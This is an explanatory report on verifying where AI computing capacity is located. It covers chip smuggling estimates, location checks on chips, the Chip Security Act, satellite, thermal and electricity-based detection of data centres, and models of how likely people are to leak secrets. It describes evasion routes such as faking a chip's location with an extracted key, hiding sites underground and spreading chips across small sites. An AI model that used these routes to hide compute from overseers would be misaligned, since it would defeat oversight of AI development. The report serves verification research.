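The combined median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity. These estimates exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent, a practice US rules generally permit.

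The lower end of the combined range is less certain than it looks. The method averages random draws from the two estimates, so errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. That is reasonable if the evidence for each is independent, but the researchers think some of the same chips probably appear in both. Either estimate alone is consistent with a total of around 200,000.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's resale estimate also draws on Grunewald and Fist's model. Epoch's total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, a newer and more powerful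 generation of Nvidia chips.

Running 660,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 1 would take about 800 MW, more than twice that site's IT power. But the study gives no location for the chips and no evidence that they are in one place. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Some chips may have reached leading developers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwells.

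Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In a June letter to the company, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) contrasted several prosecutions with an earlier statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Huang told the same committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Smuggling can occur even if Nvidia complied, because a seller can follow the rules at the first sale and still not know where its chips are a year later.

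### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. In the usual design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time it took to reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds:

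300 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The division by two accounts for the journey there and back. The chip must be within 1,500 km of Singapore, and no part of mainland China is that close. The real distance is usually much shorter, since signals in cables are about a third slower than light in a vacuum and network equipment adds delays. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Timing replies to several servers in different places narrows down the area where the chip could be.

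The private key is the main security weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this check. The method also can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. That chip may be in the wrong country, but it may also be broken, switched off, or on a secure network that is isolated from outside connections for good reasons.

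The result is also imprecise, partly by design, because owners may accept a check that reveals only a general area. Knowing the country is often enough for export controls, but a regulator looking for an undeclared site in its own country needs a much more precise location, because a chip in the declared hall and one in an unknown building 50 km away could give the same result.

### Objections to tracking

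Nvidia objected in August 2025 to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely without the user's consent and are a stronger measure than location checks. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports the company's view that its chips do not and should not have them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be firm, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it over claims that it could track, locate and disable its chips. Fortune (2025) noted that any such concern in Beijing could jeopardise Nvidia's sales in China.

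A location check does not need a kill switch, because a chip can sign a message without having a shutdown function. But Nvidia had some reason to worry about kill switches. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former chip designer who has led the push for tracking, originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects more broadly that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. Any function that answers outside messages does give attackers something more to probe. The added risk depends on the design, and a function that only signs replies is less dangerous than one that can turn off a data centre.

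The industry also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Supporters can also point to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

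Nvidia's actions have since weakened the argument further. At the end of November 2026 it said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau can audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). So tracking is feasible when the operator cooperates. Whether it can withstand an operator determined to deceive depends on how well the chip protects its key.

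### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required export licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, with the wrong user or showing signs of tampering, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

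Later versions gave companies more time and the government more choice. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of them is a periodic audit at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so under this version the act could take full effect without any chip sending a location signal. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. One advantage of allowing audits is that they can cover older chips that have no built-in location feature.

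In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act became part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill's text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), came out on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the act as part of the bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, described new requirements for businesses to track their chips and expected a House vote as early as that week. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act was very likely to pass,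 but it was not yet law.

A June 2026 text of the act from the House Rules Committee (2026) covers only chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and the test is whether they have gone illegally to "destinations of concern". The act would give the United States better records of chips in countries such as Malaysia. It would not produce records of chips that stay in the United States, so a regulator would need a different law to find an undeclared site there.

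### When the books do not balance

Even a complete registry gives an answer with a margin of error. Suppose that factories have made one million chips and the overseer has located 990,000 of them, with a counting error of up to 2 per cent:

Chips unaccounted for: 1,000,000 − 990,000 = 10,000

Possible error: 2 per cent of 1,000,000 = 20,000

The gap is smaller than the margin of error, so the true number of missing chips could be anything from zero to 30,000. If the chips are H100s running at half their peak speed, 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in under eight months, and 30,000 could do it in about two and a half. The overseer can't tell from the books alone whether there is a hidden cluster of that size or only careless bookkeeping.

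Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. For each plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency takes the stock of nuclear material at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

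Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so in principle an inspector can match every one against the registry and reduce the counting error to almost nothing. The overseer could then identify each of the 10,000 missing chips and question its last recorded holder. In practice, some errors would remain because owners forget to report breakages and replacements, or someone has falsified an entry.

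It also helps to reconcile chip counts for each owner separately. If a company has 20,000 chips, an error of 2 per cent is only 400 chips, and a gap of 10,000 would be obvious. Small gaps at hundreds of owners could still add up to a large number without any of them standing out.

The world's chip accounts are much further from balancing than the example suggests. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about 4.5 million have no publicly identified owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary use. But even if researchers traced all of them, a 2 per cent error in the total would be about 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is 466,000 chips, only slightly more, so smuggling on this scale would be hard to distinguish from an accounting error.

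### Older chips and chips from other makers

A new registry would have to start with an inventory of the millions of chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners report their chips and inspectors check the reports, after which cameras can show whether the chips stay in place. Engineers might also fit a second processor next to an existing chip to report the chip's location. Sales records from Nvidia and the server makers would give inspectors a starting list, but would not show where a chip went after an unrecorded resale.

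This gap would shrink in relative terms as new chips entered the registry. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, the older chips would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But someone could still use the older chips to break a rule that forbids a fixed level of capability, because the computation needed to reach that level falls over time.

Chips made outside the registry are a more lasting problem. A registry that covered only American designs would leave out Huawei's Ascend chips, such as those at Horinger. The two supply chains are not fully separate. FDD Action notes that investigators are looking into how TSMC's chips ended up inside one Ascend model. The defence bill also contains the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. That might slow Chinese production, but it would not reveal how many chips the factories make.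 Under a treaty, inspectors would need production records from Chinese factories as well as from TSMC.

For now, Chinese chips are also weaker. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in FDD Action (2026), estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. A developer that relied on Huawei would need many more chips, and more electricity, for the same work. An overseer without sales or factory records would have to look for the buildings, which would be somewhat easier to find because they would use more power.

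## Finding sites from the outside

An overseer looking for buildings can start with pictures from above. Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land, aircraft and drones can get closer, and thermal cameras show which equipment is hot. Two public works explain how to estimate computing capacity from such pictures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group builds its database of AI data centres. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), applies similar techniques to one site in Tennessee and another in the United Arab Emirates. Both are much more convincing about measuring known sites than about discovering unreported ones.

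### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch AI finds most of its candidate sites in company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. If the analysts know only which county a site is in, they search free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is too coarse to show equipment but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. They then look at sharper images of the most likely spots.

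Next, the analyst has to decide whether a large building is a data centre. Data halls tend to have flat, pale roofs, but so do warehouses. FAS suggests that a big building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling units with fans, rows of box-shaped backup generators, and a substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid. In images of US sites, a substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China and the Emirates it may be inside its own building. Most of these features are recognisable at 50 centimetres per pixel.

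Cooling is the most informative of the three, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat and the owner has to install enough equipment to remove it. A cooling tower has a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller has many small ones, and an analyst needs images of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better to count them. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The analyst enters the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, and the model gives the heat that each unit can remove. Then:

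IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

At one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, implies about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between the IT power and the power of the whole facility, and Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google facility needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak. The computers could therefore draw between 175 MW (210 ÷ 1.2) and 210 MW.

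An image never shows the make of chip. If no company has announced it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, which is about 1.5 kW for an H100.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right, and where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures, some of which were themselves estimates, so the errors at a new site could well be larger.

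Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can cause a larger error than miscounting fans. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so it helps to have several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI gathered six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

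### Measuring Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is a good test because its owner and its electricity company have both published figures. According to FAS, Epoch AI's calculations for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW. At 1.5 kW per chip:

200,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 130,000 chips

500,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 330,000 chips

The published figures of 300 MW and 200,000 chips fall inside both ranges. FAS appears to mean the power of the whole facility, including cooling. If so, both chip numbers should be up to 30 per cent lower, but 200,000 would still fit.

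A range this wide still shows that the site can train a frontier model and that it exceeds a 25 MW reporting threshold many times over, but it is too wide to check a declared chip count. If the owner declared 200,000 chips but installed 300,000, the cooling equipment would be consistent with either number, and the undeclared 100,000 would be a very large cluster on their own.

The substations allowed a closer estimate. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an image that labelled an existing substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW, for a total of 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI, as Musk's AI company was then called, was receiving 8 MW and 142 MW from the first two and had requested another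 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was very accurate, but it depended on the utility having labelled a similar substation at the same site.

| Evidence at Colossus 1 | Power |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | 200 to 500 MW |
| Size of the three substations | about 308 MW |
| The utility's own figures | 300 MW |
| 35 gas turbines, spring 2025 | 422 MW of generating capacity |

The last row shows why generator capacity can overstate a site's power use. Owners often install more capacity than they use at one time, and in Memphis there was a long dispute over how many turbines were running.

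### The Memphis turbines

xAI announced the project in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. The fullest account of what followed is SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. SELC is the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has represented local groups and the civil-rights organisation NAACP against the company and its regulators. Its dates are useful, but its view that xAI broke the law is one side's argument.

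Residents noticed the turbines first. In August 2024 SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department had none. The department held that the turbines did not need air permits because they were temporary, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

On 9 April 2025 SELC released aerial photographs of the site showing 35 turbines. SELC put their combined capacity at 422 MW, comparable to a nearby public gas power plant, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. Days later Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so SELC arranged another flight with a thermal camera. The thermal images, dated 24 April, showed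 more than 30 turbines operating.

Whether the turbines were legal was less clear than how many there were. ProPublica reported that SELC argued they violated the federal Clean Air Act and that the health department disagreed. FAS describes the 35 turbines as a clear breach of a permit for 15 that xAI had received in 2024. That conflicts with the other evidence, since the department had no permit on file in August 2024 and xAI did not apply for one until the following January. xAI was apparently operating without a permit, which the county considered lawful.

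In June 2025 SELC gave notice on the NAACP's behalf that it intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and on 2 July the county approved the remaining 15. SELC appealed, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within the permitted number. According to SELC, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a revised rule in January 2026 that even portable or temporary turbines require permits. This supported SELC's reading of the law, but xAI had removed the extra turbines months earlier.

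By then the dispute had moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power its second large site, Colossus 2. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November 2025, and a news organisation later filmed the plant with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in April over those xAI had already installed without permits. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW.

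xAI's defence is that it relied on the state regulator. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt, because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge accepted that the regulator had taken this position but ruled that it did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The lawsuit continues.

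In Memphis, two flights within about two weeks showed how many turbines there were and that most were running. The flights took a cheap aircraft and a camera, and FAS points out that a satellite could have counted the turbines. But the lawyers already knew which site to photograph.

### A press release against the images

Analysts can also use satellite images to check a company's account of its progress. On 15 October 2024 Khazna, which FAS describes as the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it had broken ground on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in total. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement is consistent with this, showing a perimeter and disturbed earth inside it.

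On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. FAS compared this with an image from 3 April, which shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part of the site. Images from May and June show what are probably concrete slabs being laid, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, the announcement was about four months early.

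Khazna had also said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In the April announcement, it said the initial phase would be completed in December 2026, which fits the images much better. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

Khazna overstated its progress, but an overseer would mostly worry about a developer that understated it. Comparing claims with images helps in both cases, since a developer that claims to have built only one hall cannot easily explain a picture of three roofs. The images are most useful during construction, when the foundations may even show how the racks will be arranged. Once the roof is on and the equipment is in place, a site can look the same for years.

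The Ajman images also show how hard it would have been to identify the site without prior information. A picture from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst could have seen that construction was under way, but could not have known it was a data centre.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By July 2026 the database covered more than 60 sites and roughly 27 per cent of capacity, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. By mid-September it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

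Companies could not have built that much between July and September, so most of the increase must have come from researchers adding sites that already existed. This suggests that much of the capacity missing from the map in July was probably missing because researchers had not yet added it. The same may be true of much of what is missing now.

The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. If these hold 46 per cent of the world's capacity and the rest is equally efficient, the rest needs about 18 GW:

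15.7 GW × 54 ÷ 46 ≈ 18 GW

The unmapped capacity ranges from 4 GW to 37 GW. Even 4 GW is more than three times the power of Colossus 2, currently the world's largest AI data centre. Nearly all of this capacity is presumably in ordinary commercial use, but an overseer who relied on public sources alone could not show that.

The map is also uneven across countries. Liang counted only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest. China may have fewer very large AI sites, because export controls limit its supply of chips. But the permits and utility statements that help so much in the United States are also harder to get in China.

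### Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which examines Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's roofs have few or no cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them from the estimate. The model estimated 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings, which have dense cooling.

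They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth was complete but apparently idle, and the researchers expected it to start by December.

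The 286 MW is the load the cooling equipment could support, not the power the computers draw. To get the 170 MW in its directory, Epoch AI counts only the buildings in operation and multiplies their capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. The result depends heavily on that share, which satellite images cannot confirm.

The number of chips is even more uncertain. The researchers inferred from Huawei's sales that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The results at Omaha and Colossus 1 suggest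 that they were too pessimistic about power, but the uncertainty at Horinger mostly supports their view on chips.

Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is useful evidence about the known hubs, but Horinger was never a secret. It had an official ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and the local government announced the completion of one of its buildings in September 2026.

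### Discovering a site that nobody has reported

Epoch AI has come close to discovering sites from images alone. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers noticed sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They also read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they scanned the county for freshly cleared land. They found some large buildings and recognised them as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. In both cases they had a good reason to search a small area and knew what the owner's buildings usually looked like.

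Without a lead, the search is much harder. FAS doubts that analysts can identify even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one picture of all the land in the United States, about 9.1 million square kilometres, would cost around $137 million. Governments could afford that, and some have their own satellites, but they would need new pictures regularly and people to examine them.

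Software could do much of the examining. FAS regarded automated detection as mostly conceptual in 2026, because it needs many training images and data centres resemble other industrial buildings. Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, since data centres are rare. Suppose it examined a million large buildings, of which 500 were AI data centres. If it recognised 95 per cent of the data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other buildings, it would list 475 data centres and about 10,000 buildings that were not. The overseer would need other evidence, such as electricity records, to tell them apart, but would have about 10,500 buildings to check instead of a million.

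The best time to search is during construction. Free satellite images show cleared land within days or weeks, and a large campus takes a year or more to build, so the overseer has time to ask the landowner or the electricity company what the building is for. The method is weaker when a developer moves into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis.

### Heat from orbit

A thermal camera adds evidence of activity, as it did with the turbines. Satellites can carry such cameras, but until recently their images were too coarse to be much use for a single building. On 30 March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres per pixel. FAS expects that HotSat-2 could detect heat from the walls and roofs of data halls, from chillers and from substations. It recommends research on this but does not report a test.

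At 3.5 metres per pixel, a hall 200 metres long would span nearly 60 pixels, while one of the large fans at Omaha would cover one or two. The satellite should therefore be able to show whether a large hall is warm, and perhaps which of several halls are in use, but counting equipment would still require sharper images. A series of pictures over several months might show when a finished building started up, which at Horinger would be better evidence than a wisp of vapour.

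Bakeries and foundries are also hot, and the weather, time of day and type of cooling all affect a thermal reading. For a small site, an aircraft or drone gives a much sharper picture than a satellite. In the United States, however, pointing a thermal camera at a home generally counts as a search.

### Electricity data

An electricity company can identify its largest customers from its billing records. Those records also show how much power a site actually uses, which images cannot. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so a 300 MW site would typically use 180 to 240 MW. A jump from almost nothing to 200 MW would show when operations began far more precisely than a picture of cars outside.

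An overseer could ask every electricity company for its customers above, say, 10 MW and compare the list with the register of declared sites. Many of the customers missing from the register would be smelters, chemical works or hospitals, which an official could often confirm with a phone call. But the list would leave out power that a site generates for itself. At Southaven the gas turbines were in a different state from the computers they supplied, so an overseer would also have needed gas records from the turbines' state.

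Illegal cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of whether officials can find much smaller sites. Miners earn new coins by running racks of specialised computers day and night, which looks a lot like AI work to an electricity company. In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally for mining. The ministry put the losses between 2020 and August 2025 at about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion).

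These numbers give a rough idea of how small the sites were. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the losses correspond to about 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Over the 68 months, that is a continuous load of about 200 MW, two thirds of the supply to Colossus 1. If all the premises had run for the whole period, each would have drawn an average of only 15 kW, enough for ten H100s. Most of them probably ran for a shorter time and drew more, but inspectors still found thousands of sites far too small to pick out in a satellite image.

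They had an advantage that an AI overseer might lack, because these miners were stealing electricity. An electricity company can compare the power it sends to a district with the power its customers pay for, and has a strong financial reason to investigate any gap. An AI site that pays its bills creates no gap, so the overseer would have to notice unusual consumption. The Malaysian count also covers only the premises that inspectors found, and the losses built up over more than five years.

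China's experience with bitcoin mining is less encouraging for overseers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, uses data from some mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards) to estimate where bitcoin is mined. After the Chinese government cracked down on mining in mid-2021, the country's recorded share of world mining fell to zero in July and August. It was back at about 22 per cent in September and was 21 per cent in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers concluded that there was substantial covert mining in China.

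Bitcoin mining worldwide drew somewhat over 10 GW at the time, so a fifth of it would have been around 2 GW, more than Colossus 2 draws today. A government with close control of its electricity system had banned mining, yet a great deal of it was still running months later. The estimate is rough, because the pools that shared data represented only part of the industry and could be wrong about where their members were. Some local officials may also have known about the mining and tolerated it, which would make this a failure of enforcement more than of detection.

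Mining is much easier to scatter than frontier training because each mining machine can work almost independently. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers put many of them together. The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence about whether a 2 GW training site could escape notice. It is more relevant to small-scale AI research, or to running copies of a finished model, which a few servers can do.

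### Small, shared and underground sites

FAS limits its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. A 50 MW site is small by current standards, but it could hold about 33,000 H100s, which at half their peak speed would reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Such a site also has a hundred times the power at which the European regulation requires a data centre to report. Satellites therefore cover poorly a wide range of sites that matter to an overseer. Electricity records are better for finding these sites, because even a 1 MW customer stands out on a list of bills.

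An analyst can measure a shared hall but can't tell how much of it each tenant uses. Even the boundary of a site can take some work to establish. Meta's Prometheus, for example, consists of tents, rented halls and Meta's own buildings, according to Epoch AI's notes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A substation next to a hall may also serve neighbouring buildings.

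An underground site would still need a power supply and a way to release heat, and the excavation would be visible while it lasted. But an analyst could not measure the halls and might see only part of the cooling equipment, so there would be little data for the usual estimate. Epoch AI's cooling model and the FAS study cover only surface buildings, and neither gives an error rate for anything else. For a private shelter with an ordinary electricity supply, overhead images could show little beyond a large excavation.

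## Learning about sites from people and records

An overseer who cannot see a hidden data hall may still hear about it from people who dug the foundations, wired the building, sold the equipment or paid the bills. Baker and colleagues treat these people as a separate source of evidence, which is strong because it is hard to get a large group to keep a secret. An overseer could start using this source at short notice because it requires no new technology. It also works against a developer that spreads its chips over many small buildings, since doing so usually involves more people.

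### Who knows about a site

Each group knows only some of the facts about a site. Builders know a hall's location and size, and an electrician knows how much power it can draw, which gives a rough limit on the number of chips. Suppliers know what they delivered, and finance and legal staff see the contracts. Researchers know what the computers are doing but may not know which building the chips are in. An overseer might therefore need an electrician to establish that a site exists and a researcher to explain what it is for.

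Unusual sites can make witnesses easier to find. Few companies have built an underwater data centre, so an overseer who suspected that a secret one existed would have a short list of firms to ask.

Training earlier frontier models involved hundreds of researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. The companies did not all define a contributor the same way, and the GPT-4 count leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. The lists probably also omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a named contributor may have worked on one small component and not known where the training took place.

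### How likely someone is to talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any given year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If N people know the secret for t years, the expected number of leaks is N × p × t. The chance of at least one leak is then approximately:

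P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

Suppose that 500 people, about as many as contributed to Llama 3, know about a secret site for two years. Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about 4 in a million:

500 × 0.000004 × 2 = 0.004, so P ≈ 0.4 per cent

If each person's chance is 1 in 1,000 instead:

500 × 0.001 × 2 = 1, so P ≈ 63 per cent

Grimes's own equation uses the yearly probability of a leak instead of the expected number of leaks used here. The two equations agree closely when leaks are rare, but at 1 in 1,000 his gives 54 per cent.

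The gap between 0.4 and 63 per cent comes entirely from p, which nobody has measured for people who work on AI. Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to p. For PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, p is about 4 in a million. For the FBI, with 500 people over six years, it is 245 in a million, which would raise the chance in the example to 22 per cent.

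Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, objects that three exposed secrets cannot show how often secrets come out, because nobody can count the ones that never did. Leaving those out makes Grimes's rates too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who could have known, which makes the rates too low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the agency's entire staff. If only 300 knew about the programme, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and the chance in the example would rise from 0.4 to 34 per cent.

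Grimes acknowledges both problems. He used large headcounts because he was testing popular conspiracy theories and wanted to give them every advantage. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means an overseer shouldn't treat 4 in a million as a best guess. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses the same rate without re-estimating it.

The formula is more useful for showing what changes the odds. An overseer can raise p by protecting and rewarding people who report, and an operator can lower N by telling fewer people. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret*, points out that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small group that never needs new members. That description fits a few people running a finished model on one server much better than it fits a large data centre, which needs repairs, spare parts and replacement staff.

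Automated AI research would reduce N. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading developers, and if 50 people could do the work of 500, the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000 would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI did all the engineering, some people would remain, including executives and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Most of them would know that the site existed, but few would know what it was doing. Baker and colleagues also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but would probably need a person to do it, who could then become a witness.

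### Biopreparat

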